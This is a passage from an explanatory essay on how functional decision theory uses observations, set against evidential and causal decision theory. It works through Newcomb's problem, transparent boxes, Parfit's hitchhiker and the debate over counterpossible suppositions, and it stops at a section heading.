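# How functional decision theory uses observations when it evaluates counterfactual outcomes

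## Predictors, observations and the two older decision theories

Under functional decision theory (FDT), a rational agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that leads to the best outcome. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposed it as a rival to two older theories. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the action that would be the best news. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she chooses the action with the best causal effects. The three theories agree in most everyday decisions. They disagree when something in the agent's surroundings varies with her choice but isn't caused by it. The standard case involves a predictor, who works out in advance what the agent will do and acts on the prediction.

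The theories also differ in how they use observations, meaning whatever the agent has seen before she chooses. Under EDT and CDT, she updates her beliefs on her observations and then compares her options using the updated beliefs. FDT's published formula has no such step. The effect of this difference depends on what updating is, how it differs from supposing that one acts, and where the observation appears in the formulas of EDT and CDT.

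### Expected utility and conditional probability

All three theories tell the agent to maximize expected utility. She assigns each possible outcome a utility, a number that measures how much she wants it. For each option, she multiplies the utility of every outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. If she studies, she has a 90% chance of passing (utility 1) and a 10% chance of failing (utility −8). If she has fun instead, she has a 20% chance of passing (utility 5) and an 80% chance of failing (utility −2). The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of having fun is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

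The student would be wrong to conclude that she shouldn't study because fun is better than study both if she is going to pass (5 against 1) and if she is going to fail (−2 against −8). That argument treats passing as already fixed, when it depends on what she does. Supporters of EDT and CDT accuse each other of a similar mistake because they disagree about which kind of dependence counts.

EDT needs only conditional probability. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the probability that both are true divided by the probability that B is true. For example, a fair die has a 1/6 chance of showing a six, but a 1/3 chance given that it shows an even number. An agent conditions, or updates, on something she has learnt by replacing every probability with its value given that information. This rules out the possibilities in which the information is false and raises the probabilities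 of the rest by the same factor, so that they sum to 1. Her prior, P, consists of her probabilities before she takes the observation into account.

### Observing and intervening

Conditioning is the right way to update on an observation, but a poor model of action. Pearl (2013), in *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, uses the example of a barometer. Someone who sees the reading drop should expect a storm, but someone who forces the needle down to the same reading should not. Conditioning on "the barometer reads x" treats the two cases alike because the event is the same in both.

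Pearl's remedy is a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Each variable has a rule that gives its value, or its probabilities, from the values of its direct causes. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the rule for X with X = x and keeps all the other rules. One then recomputes only the variables downstream of X.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob controls the gas level, the gas level controls the flame, and the flame cooks the meat. Suppose the knob is on high and the meat is coming out well done. An intervention that sets the flame to low makes the meat rare and leaves the knob on high. An observer who merely saw a low flame would also conclude that somebody had probably turned the knob down.

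In a second example from the same entry, the two operations lead to opposite advice. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency that she cannot feel. It tends to make her eat a banana and to give her a migraine, but bananas do not cause migraines. She has the deficiency with probability 0.2. If she has it, she has a 0.9 chance of eating a banana and a 0.9 chance of a migraine; if she doesn't, each chance is 0.1. A banana is worth 1 to her and a migraine −20.

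If Cheryl conditions on eating the banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65, compared with 0.12 if she conditions on abstaining. The expected utilities are roughly −12 for eating and −2.4 for abstaining, so under EDT, at least in its simplest form, she should abstain. If she intervenes on her eating, she cuts the arrow from the deficiency to eating the banana. The probability of a migraine is then 0.26 either way, and the expected utilities are −4.2 for eating and −5.2 for abstaining, so under CDT she should eat it. Many philosophers count this in CDT's favor, since abstaining would deprive Cheryl of a pleasure without making a migraine less likely.

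### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case on the other side, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969. An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would one-box. The predictor has since left, and the contents of box B can no longer change.

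| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent conditions on each action in turn. Given that she one-boxes, box B is full with probability 0.99; given that she two-boxes, it is full with probability 0.01. She therefore compares these two sums:

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

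The EDT agent takes one box. Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 as the first figure in their discussion of EDT, a slip that does not change the agent's choice. Their own probabilities give $990,000, which they print a little later for an FDT agent facing the same boxes.

A CDT agent intervenes on her action. Her graph has no arrow from the action to the contents of box B, so she uses the same probability p that the box is full in both of her calculations.

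One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing is better by exactly $1,000, whatever p is. She therefore takes both boxes, and she almost always leaves with $1,000 because the predictor foresaw her choice.

Philosophers have disagreed about these answers for more than fifty years. One-boxers point out that people who take one box nearly always become millionaires, while people who take both rarely do. Two-boxers reply with a thought experiment, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out in detail. A friend who wants the agent to do well has seen inside box B. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend would advise her to take both boxes. The agent knows this without hearing from the friend, so two-boxers conclude that she should take both. On this view, the wealth of one-boxers proves little. Business-class passengers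 are richer than economy passengers, but flying business class did not make them rich. Likewise, one-boxers end up richer than two-boxers because box B was already full when they chose.

A CDT agent who can bind herself in advance treats Newcomb's predictor differently from a hidden medical cause, as Yudkowsky (2010) shows in *Timeless Decision Theory*. Before the predictor makes a prediction, she would irrevocably resolve to take only box B, because the resolution would cause the predictor to fill it. In Yudkowsky's medical case, which has the same structure as Cheryl's, a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them throat abscesses, while the gum itself gives some protection. The agent has no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, however early she gets the chance. Allan Gibbard and William Harper treated the two cases as copies of each other in their 1978 defence of CDT. The difference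 counts against that treatment, though it does not prove that the agent should one-box once the prediction is in the past. FDT's supporters want a single rule under which the agent takes one box and also chews the gum.

### World-models and hypotheticals

Yudkowsky and Soares put the theories into a common form. The agent has a world-model M, her picture of how things are. For each available action a, she alters M to get a hypothetical, a picture of how things would be if she did a. She then takes the action whose hypothetical has the highest expected utility. She uses these hypotheticals to make a decision and need not believe what they depict. Yudkowsky and Soares compare them to notes on scratch paper.

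Their equation (1) puts the general form in symbols:

EU(a) = Σⱼ P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) · U(oⱼ)

Here the oⱼ are the possible outcomes, U gives their utilities, x is what the agent has observed, and P(a ↪ oⱼ ; x) is the probability of outcome oⱼ in the hypothetical for action a. The hooked arrow is a placeholder whose meaning depends on each theory's account of what kind of world-model the agent should have and how she should build hypotheticals from it. Following the philosopher James Joyce, Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the theories share an account of how to value outcomes and differ only in the standpoint from which an agent should judge what her actions would lead to.

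For EDT the world-model is a probability distribution that the agent has updated on x, and she builds the hypothetical for a by conditioning on a as well. This is equation (2):

EDT(P, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | OBS = x, ACT = a)

V is the utility of the outcome, E is the expected value, and argmaxₐ picks the action a with the highest expected value. ACT is the variable for the agent's action, and OBS is the variable for her observation. EDT leaves out any action to which the agent gives probability 0, because conditioning on an event with probability 0 is undefined. An EDT agent who was certain from the start that she would two-box would therefore two-box, whatever she knew about the predictor.

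For CDT the world-model is a pair: the distribution P and a causal graph G. The agent builds the hypothetical for a by intervening on ACT. This is equation (3):

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

Conditioning on an action can give a different result from intervening on it with the do operator. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Given that she picks up the $1, she probably had a good reason; perhaps a stranger nearby is paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she simply took the $1 instead of the $100, she would be $99 poorer. EDT uses the first kind of supposition and CDT uses the second.

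Both equations include the term OBS = x, though many other presentations leave it out. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, for example, defines both theories with a single probability function that represents the agent's current beliefs, including what she has observed. For EDT and CDT, the two notations are equivalent. The explicit term becomes useful when a theory uses P without conditioning on the observation.

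### What the observation does in the two formulas

In equation (2) the agent conditions on the observation and the action together, and the order makes no difference. Suppose a blood test shows, before breakfast, that Cheryl has the deficiency. The probability of a migraine is now 0.9 whether or not she eats the banana, so the expected utility of eating it is 1 − 18 = −17 and that of abstaining is −18. If the test shows that she is healthy, the figures are −1 and −2. In both cases an EDT agent now eats the banana, as a CDT agent would have done even without the test. Eating the banana was bad news only because it was evidence of the deficiency, and after the test it provides no further evidence. Defenders of EDT use a similar argument, the "tickle defence", to claim that in realistic medical cases the agent's own cravings would already have given her the information she needs.

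An EDT agent may also pay to avoid an observation. In an exercise in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the predictor in Newcomb's problem threatens to show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays $100,000. She knows beforehand that once she has seen the contents, EDT will favour taking both boxes, whether the opaque box is full or empty. If the predictor's 99% accuracy carries over to this version, her expected payoff is $11,000 if she refuses to pay and $990,000 − $100,000 = $890,000 if she pays and then takes only the opaque box without seeing inside, so she pays. A CDT agent would pay nothing, since she takes both boxes either way.

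Equation (3) combines two operations, intervening and conditioning, and the agent could do either first. Pearl reads P(y | do(x), z) as the probability of y when someone holds X at x and observes z. *Formalizing Statistical Causality via Modal Logic* (2022) explicitly places the conditioning on z after the intervention. On this reading of equation (3), the agent intervenes first, setting ACT to a and recomputing everything downstream, and then conditions by keeping only the scenarios in which OBS has the value x. Alternatively, she could condition on the observation first, then set ACT to a and recompute.

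For CDT the two orders give the same result. An intervention can affect only what lies downstream of it, and the agent makes her observation before she acts. So in any given scenario, OBS has the same value whether she sets ACT to one-boxing, sets it to two-boxing or leaves it alone. The condition OBS = x therefore leaves the same scenarios for every action, and these are the ones that would have remained if she had updated at the outset. The observation may greatly change her beliefs about the world, but it cannot make one option look better by removing scenarios only from that option's hypothetical.

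The order of intervening and conditioning matters when the observation lies downstream of the intervention. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a patient has failed to recover from a disease, and nobody knows whether she took a certain drug. Her doctor wants to know whether she would have recovered with it. If he intervenes first, he sets the drug to "taken" and then keeps only the scenarios in which she does not recover. The probability of recovery in those scenarios is zero, even if the drug is a miracle cure. If he conditions first, her failure to recover makes it less likely that she took the drug and more likely that she has a weak immune system. He then sets the drug to "taken" and uses these revised beliefs to recompute the probability that she recovers, which need not be zero. Conditioning first suits questions about what would have happened, because the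 observation is evidence about the actual world, where the intervention may never have taken place.

Updating first requires a more detailed model, however. Suppose Ted was exposed to asbestos and has lung cancer, and we want to know whether he would have escaped cancer without the exposure. Among people like him, the cancer rate is 11% with exposure and 6% without. These rates are consistent with asbestos having made the difference for anywhere from 5 in 11 exposed patients to all of them, so the probability that Ted would have escaped is between 0.45 and 1. A graph with probabilities attached cannot narrow this range. Narrowing it requires the full equations, which specify how each kind of person would respond to each level of exposure.

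### Where functional decision theory came from

FDT grew out of discussions on the online forum LessWrong. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) described a decision algorithm that takes all its memories and sensory data as an input X and works out what would follow if it returned one output on X rather than another. It does no explicit Bayesian updating. The post dates from 13 August 2009, and the name "updateless decision theory" (UDT) came later (*Timeline of decision theory*). The following year Yudkowsky published timeless decision theory, which adds nodes for the outputs of computations to causal graphs and treats the agent's decision as one of these outputs. On 18 March 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both Yudkowsky and Soares worked, introduced FDT as its proposal for a general-purpose decision theory (*New paper*, 2017). The paper it announced,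 *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), calls FDT a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and Soares's longer exposition, which contains the equations above, appeared the same year, and *The Journal of Philosophy* published a version of the Damascus paper under the same title in May 2020 (Levinstein and Soares, 2020). FDT keeps CDT's graph and its do operator, but the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function. Because a predictor may have acted on a model of that function before she saw anything, her observations can depend on the output she is choosing.

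## How functional decision theory uses an observation

Yudkowsky and Soares put FDT into symbols in their equation (4):

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

The expression FDT(P, G, x) occurs twice in the equation. On the left, it stands for the action the agent takes. Inside the do operator, it names a variable in her world-model, and the paper underlines P, G and x there to mark the difference. The agent sets this variable to each available action in turn and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

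Where CDT's equation (3) has "do(ACT = a), OBS = x", equation (4) has a different variable inside the do operator and no condition OBS = x.

### The inputs

The prior P has to cover mathematical facts as well as physical ones. It might include a variable for the value of 6288 + 1048, and should assign almost all of that variable's probability to 7336. It must include variables for the outputs of decision functions. The input x is still the observation. G is a graph like the one in CDT, except that some of its arrows start from mathematical variables.

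The variable FDT(P, G, x) is part of the model, P and G, named in its own arguments. This self-reference is harmless because the agent can have a variable for the output of her computation without knowing its value, just as she can have one for the millionth digit of pi. A theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

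Obtaining the graph is a bigger difficulty. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent already has a correct one, so that she can use Pearl's do operator. Ideally, she would have an operator that takes any logical sentence and returns her probabilities on the supposition that the sentence is true, but they do not know how to define one. CDT also takes its graph as given, but Pearl worked out how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares have no such method for the arrows that FDT adds. They call finding one perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT, and are unsure whether it can be done within Pearl's framework.

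### Subjunctive dependence

The arrows in G represent subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, the behavior of both subjunctively depends on that function. Their example is a pair of calculators working out 6288 + 1048 on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who sees one display 7336 can be fairly sure that the other will too, though neither calculator affects the other. Calculators that humans and aliens had built independently, on different sides of the universe, would agree just as reliably, so the match does not require a common cause in the calculators' history.

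Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris writes down whatever a calculator displays, she would have written something different had the display been different. Correlation alone does not establish subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

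Newcomb's predictor resembles a second calculator because her model of the agent, to the extent that it is accurate, gives the same output as the agent's decision function. So when an FDT agent imagines her decision function giving a different output, she imagines a different prediction as well as a different action. Cheryl's potassium deficiency involves no model of her reasoning, so no arrow leads from her decision function to the deficiency, and under FDT she eats the banana.

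An imperfect model of the agent would match her only most of the time, so the graph has to reflect how closely two different functions resemble each other. Soares and Levinstein concede that there is no full theory of this. Yudkowsky and Soares simply stipulate the resemblance in their examples, where a separate variable makes the prediction match the agent's output 99% of the time.

### How the observation selects a variable

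An FDT agent's model has a separate variable for her output on each observation she might make. If a box may be full or empty, the model contains FDT(P, G, full), her output on seeing it full, and FDT(P, G, empty), her output on seeing it empty. Her observation determines which of these variables she chooses a value for, and it has no other role in Equation (4). In both cases she calculates with the same prior, in which the box might be full or empty.

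A CDT agent who observes y instead of x changes her condition from OBS = x to OBS = y, and so rules out different possibilities. An FDT agent sets a different variable and rules out nothing. (Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which she chooses a whole policy, but they use single actions in the paper for simplicity.)

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The effect is clearest in a variant of Newcomb's problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher's 2006 book *Good and Real*. Both boxes are now transparent. Box A holds $1,000 as before. The predictor put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B after seeing both boxes full. She is right 99% of the time. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

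EDT and CDT agents both condition on OBS = full. The contents of box B are then certain, whichever action they go on to consider, and they compare the same two figures:

One-boxing: $1,000,000

Two-boxing: $1,001,000

Both agents take both boxes, as long as the EDT agent gave two-boxing some prior probability. The predictor can foresee this, so such agents nearly always find box B empty and leave with $1,000.

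The FDT agent sets FDT(P, G, full). In her graph this variable affects the prediction, and the prediction affects what is in box B and therefore what she sees. What she sees then determines which of her output variables controls her action. Let q be the probability that she two-boxes on seeing an empty box. There are four branches:

| Output set for a full box | Predictor | What the agent sees | Variable that controls her action | Payoff |
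|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Right (99%) | Full box | FDT(P, G, full) | $1,000,000 |
| One-box | Wrong (1%) | Empty box | FDT(P, G, empty) | $1,000 with probability q, otherwise $0 |
| Two-box | Right (99%) | Empty box | FDT(P, G, empty) | $1,000 with probability q, otherwise $0 |
| Two-box | Wrong (1%) | Full box | FDT(P, G, full) | $1,001,000 |

Suppose she sets the variable to one-boxing. The predictor is probably right, in which case she sees a full box, takes it and gets $1,000,000. If the predictor is wrong, she sees an empty box. FDT(P, G, empty) then determines her action, so the output she just set has no effect on it, and she gets $1,000 × q on average.

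One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10q

If the agent sets the variable to two-boxing, she will probably see an empty box, and FDT(P, G, empty) will again determine her action. She will see a full box and take both boxes only if the predictor has made a mistake.

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990q

Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010 as "$110,00", but this does not affect the result. Since q is between 0 and 1, one-boxing is better by at least $979,010, so the agent leaves box A.

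The same equation also determines q. If the agent sees an empty box, she sets FDT(P, G, empty). The prediction depends only on what she would do on seeing a full box, so this variable has no effect on it. Given that she one-boxes on seeing a full box, she has a 1% chance of finding box B empty, in which case also taking box A gains her $1,000. Her expected utility is $990,010 if she two-boxes when box B is empty and $990,000 if she doesn't, so she two-boxes, and q is 1. An FDT agent therefore responds to what she sees, taking one box when box B is full and both when it is empty, although she uses the same prior each time.

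With q = 1, she would one-box on seeing a full box even if the predictor were right only slightly more than half the time. But if she also conditioned on OBS = full after setting the variable, she would discard the branches with an empty box, compare $1,000,000 with $1,001,000, and take both boxes.

### Imagining an empty box while looking at a full one

To evaluate two-boxing, the agent imagines a scenario in which box B is 99% likely to be empty, even though she can see a million dollars in it. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this ("then so be it") because they hold that she should ask what the entire universe would look like if her decision function had a different output.

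She believes throughout that the box is full, so they don't think she is confused about it. They add that CDT agents also imagine impossible things. Suppose a CDT agent faces a perfect predictor in the original problem, takes both boxes, and finds only $1,000. Asked what would have happened if he had taken only box B, he says that he would have left with nothing, which would mean that the perfect predictor had made a mistake.

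Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who defends CDT and had refereed the paper for a journal, rejects the comparison in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). As he understands CDT, an agent who considers one-boxing imagines a world in which her decision function outputs one-boxing, and such a world is possible.

Schwarz also objects to presenting FDT's hypotheticals as answers to "What would happen if I did this?" In most of the two-boxing hypothetical above, the agent sees an empty box, and the output she is evaluating doesn't affect what she does. If q were 0, she would take only one box in those scenarios, yet they would still count towards the value of "two-boxing". She is supposing that FDT has a certain output for a certain input, and Schwarz recommends stating the theory that way.

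### Parfit's hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares try to make one-boxing look less strange by comparing it with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from an ATM there and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. For the agent, being left to die is as bad as losing $1,000,000. Once she reaches the city, she must decide whether to pay.

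A CDT or EDT agent conditions on having arrived. She then compares losing $1,000 with losing nothing, so she doesn't pay. Because she can foresee this in the desert, she cannot honestly promise to pay, and the driver almost certainly leaves her there.

For an FDT agent the observation is that she is in the city, so she sets FDT(P, G, city). This variable affects whether the driver picks her up:

Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

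Refusing: 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) + 0.01 × $0 = −$990,000

She pays. Adding $1,001,000 to each figure gives $990,010 and $11,000, the values of one-boxing and two-boxing when q = 1. Reaching the city corresponds to finding box B full, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving box A behind.

Even so, some philosophers would pay the driver and take both transparent boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of how the two problems are framed. The first emphasizes death in the desert, and the second emphasizes the $1,000 left behind. An agent who refuses to pay the driver also betrays someone who saved her life. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust.

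A causal theorist can explain the moral element differently. Schwarz says that to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. If she cared enough about the driver, she would pay while still following CDT. This may account for ordinary judgments about the hitchhiker, but a CDT agent who cares only about her own survival and money would still die in the desert.

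### Whether it is rational to leave the $1,000 behind

A CDT or EDT agent who knew in advance that she would face the transparent boxes would choose to commit to taking only box B. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to commit to an action, it is also rational to predictably act as though one had committed. Committing takes foresight and may cost money, while an FDT agent gets the same benefit without having to commit. They also expect a correct decision theory to endorse its own use. A CDT agent who could rewrite her own decision-making would stop using CDT for future problems of this kind.

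In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz replies that an agent who binds herself turns her future self into an automaton, who later carries out the plan without deciding anything. He is willing to grant that an ideally rational agent would bind herself if she could, and would then take one box. But he denies that an agent who is still free to choose could rationally decide to take only one.

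Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, separates dispositions from acts in a similar way. He argues against David Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the agent's interest. Parfit imagines that a robber threatens to kill Parfit's children unless he unlocks his safe. Parfit takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who sees him take it, realizes that threats are now useless. While insane, Parfit burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. He argues that taking the drug was rational but burning the manuscripts was irrational.

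This is a good objection to Gauthier's principle, but it does not apply to equation (4). The robber gives up because he saw Parfit take the drug, and he would give up whether or not the manuscripts burned, so an FDT agent would have no reason to choose the output "burn".

Another of Parfit's examples is closer to the transparent boxes. Two people share a desert island, and neither can hide his intentions. One keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The victim makes himself ignore threats, which should end them because the aggressor can usually foresee how the victim will act. Then, in a momentary lapse, the aggressor threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Parfit thinks it would still be irrational to refuse. An FDT agent would weigh a small chance of being blown up against a much larger chance of slavery, and might refuse. Parfit and a defender of FDT can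 agree that it was wise to acquire the disposition but disagree about whether to act on it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also appeal to the principle that a fully rational agent never expects new information to make her worse off. An EDT agent would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing whether box B was full, much as she pays in the opaque version to avoid being shown the contents. An FDT agent expects no harm from looking. But Yudkowsky and Soares use the principle only against EDT. A CDT agent would again pay nothing, so the principle gives her no reason to switch to FDT. I. J. Good offered a proof of the principle in 1967, but Schwarz has discussed counterexamples.

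Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from the payoffs. If a 99% accurate predictor repeatedly sets up the transparent boxes, FDT agents average $990,010, while CDT and EDT agents average $11,000. They say it would be strange to have to hide decision theory textbooks from loved ones in case they adopted the correct theory and did worse.

In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), David Lewis gave the two-boxers' reply in the original problem, that the predictor had reserved the million for people she expected to choose irrationally. He then asked whether one-boxers had to accept that a good enough predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turned out to be, and concluded that they did not. Suppose a predictor announces that she will leave a million for anyone she expects to choose irrationally by EDT's standard. Once the agent believes this, making the supposedly irrational choice would be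 excellent news, so EDT counts it as rational, which contradicts the supposition. Lewis called the dispute a standoff, because one-boxers can consistently keep treating their wealth as evidence that they are right while two-boxers keep dismissing it, also consistently.

A predictor can penalize one-boxers more easily by looking at what they would do in a different problem. In a case Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if and only if she has worked out that the agent would two-box in Newcomb's original problem. Everyone who faces the demon takes both boxes. Those who would have one-boxed in the original problem get $1,000, and those who would have two-boxed get $1,001,000.

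Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair. They claim superiority for FDT only where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behavior in the problem at hand. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, because in both problems the demon rewards people for a disposition. The distinction has some basis, since Newcomb's predictor responds to the choice the agent is making, but Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they cannot yet define fairness formally. For example, a game might punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of a particular FDT agent. That agent would always lose and others might win, although the outcome depends only on what each player does.

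Schwarz also questions how they measure an agent's success. Among agents who see that box B is full, CDT agents leave with $1,000 more than FDT agents. FDT agents do better only if one also counts how often each kind of agent finds the box full. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent should count this, but he doesn't think it determines what an agent should do with the boxes in front of her.

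He adds a case in which FDT agents seem to do worse over their whole lives. Someone knows that having children would make him miserable. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT's output were "remain childless", he would quite possibly not exist, and he prefers a miserable existence to none. Under FDT, he should therefore have children, even though he already exists and has nothing to gain by it.

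### Supposing that a function has a different output

To use equation (4), an agent must imagine her decision function returning an output that it does not return. But a function has its outputs by logical necessity. If FDT(P, G, full) is one-boxing, there is no possible world in which it is two-boxing, just as there is none in which 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Philosophers call a conditional that starts from an impossible supposition a "counterpossible". Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that there is no satisfactory account of reasoning about counterpossibles.

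Schwarz explains that supposing a mathematical falsehood could cause problems, because everything follows from one. In a proof by contradiction, a mathematician supposes something false, such as that there is a largest prime, and accepts whatever follows. By this standard, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. The agent's probabilities might also become incoherent, because she would presumably remain certain of the axioms of arithmetic, and some of these certainties entail that her supposition is false.

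The do operator avoids the explosion of consequences because the agent recomputes only the variables that the arrows lead to. The result therefore depends on which arrows the graph contains. Schwarz asks whether an agent who supposes a different output for one problem may hold her outputs for other problems fixed. The calculation for the transparent boxes assumes that she may, since q stays the same whichever value she gives to FDT(P, G, full). The assumption seems natural, but both outputs come from the same formula, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer no general rule for when an agent may change one and keep the other.

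They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about unsettled conjectures, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. People also think about how other people's predictions depend on their choices, and an FDT agent needs only this limited kind of counterpossible. The comparison with conjectures is imperfect, however, because a mathematician doesn't know whether the conjecture is true, while an FDT agent may be almost certain that she will one-box and must still suppose that her function outputs two-boxing.

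Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that the agent could avoid this problem by asking what would happen if she used a different function. The predictor has modeled the function she actually uses, so to keep the prediction in line with her action, she would still have to suppose that this function behaved differently.

Kocurek defends a version of the idea that avoids their objection. The phrase "my decision procedure" is ambiguous, like "the winner of the lottery". "The winner could have been French" may mean that the actual winner could have had another nationality, or that a French person could have won. Likewise, "my decision procedure" may refer to the function that the agent actually runs, or to whichever function she runs in the scenario she is imagining. Kocurek proposes that she use the second reading when she supposes "my decision procedure outputs two-boxing". This is an ordinary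 possibility, because she might have run a different function. A reliable predictor would then have modeled that function and left box B empty. According to Kocurek, the agent still one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and FDT's other standard verdicts are unchanged. Schwarz had similarly suggested that the agent suppose she is the kind of agent who chooses a certain option.

It is less clear that the proposal works when an agent faces an exact copy of herself. If she supposes she runs a different function, she needs a further reason to suppose her copy does too. Under equation (4), she needs no such reason because she changes the output of the function they share.

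Kocurek's proposal works for most people, who do not know which procedure they follow. The problem returns for an agent who is certain which function she runs, and who would remain certain even supposing its output were different. Such an agent might be a theorist so convinced of a decision theory that she is sure she would follow it whatever it recommended, or an artificial agent with access to its own source code. Kocurek notes that FDT's developers had artificial agents in mind from the start.

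For these agents, Kocurek proposes treating an impossible supposition as a change in the meaning of words. An agent who supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 3159 considers an interpretation of the symbols that makes the sentence true. A theorist can describe this state of mind with ordinary, coherent probabilities, which answers one of Schwarz's worries. The agent must still select a few reasonable interpretations from a vast number, and Kocurek gives no general method for choosing them.

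## When judging by the prior gives the same answer as updating

An FDT agent never conditions on what she sees, so she may seem unable to learn from experience. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she responds to evidence by setting a different variable, but this doesn't guarantee that she reacts sensibly. She might see a forecast of rain, set the variable for that forecast, and still choose as if she had learnt nothing about the weather.

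In most decisions, the agent chooses what she would have chosen after updating. We can see why by splitting the expected utility in equation (4) according to what she observes.

### Splitting expected utility by observation

Write Fₓ for FDT(P, G, x), the agent's output on observation x. When she sets Fₓ to a, she gets a range of scenarios. In some of them she observes x, and in the rest she observes something else. Her expected utility is the sum of what these two groups contribute:

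E(V | do(Fₓ = a)) = Pₐ(x) · E(V | do(Fₓ = a), OBS = x) + Rₐ

Pₐ(x) is the probability that she observes x if her output on x is a. The expectation that follows it is the value of choosing a, given that she observes x. Rₐ is the sum, over all the other observations, of the probability of each one times the expected utility of the scenarios in which she makes it.

This equation holds in every decision problem. Now suppose that the agent is equally likely to observe x whichever output she sets, so that Pₐ(x) is simply P(x). Suppose also that Rₐ is the same number for every a. The difference in value between options a and b is then

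P(x) · [E(V | do(Fₓ = a), OBS = x) − E(V | do(Fₓ = b), OBS = x)]

An agent who conditions on x evaluates only the part in square brackets. An FDT agent multiplies that part by P(x). As long as P(x) is greater than 0, this cannot change which option scores highest.

The agent who conditions still uses FDT's graph, so she is not a CDT agent. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, call this kind of theory "updateful FDT". Suppose it is raining when she faces the original Newcomb's problem, and the predictor knew that it would be. Her choice doesn't affect the chance of rain, and her output on seeing rain makes no difference on dry days, so updating on the rain doesn't change her choice. She takes one box either way, while a CDT agent takes both. Yudkowsky and Soares give a condition under which FDT agrees with both CDT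 and EDT, roughly that nothing correlates with the agent's action unless the action causes it. They state it only for decisions without an observation.

*Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) proves a general result of the same kind from statistics by contradiction. Suppose a rule that assigns an action to every possible set of data is the best rule judged by the prior, but for some data with positive probability, a different action would be better after updating. Switching to the better action only for those data would produce a rule that does better by the prior, which contradicts the assumption that the original rule was best. The argument holds because a statistician's response to some data affects neither how likely those data are nor what happens when she gets different data.

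The result also depends on her having a single prior and maximizing expected utility. *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities* (2014) considers agents who have a set of priors and choose the rule with the best worst case. Suppose such an agent must guess whether Y is 0 or 1, and knows that Y is 1 with probability 2/3. Before guessing, she will see another variable, X, but she doesn't know how X and Y are related. If she chooses a rule in advance, she should always guess 1, which is wrong a third of the time. Once she has seen X, the probability that Y is 1 could be anything, so she guards against the worst case by guessing at random. An FDT agent avoids this conflict because she has only one prior.

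### An umbrella and a weather forecast

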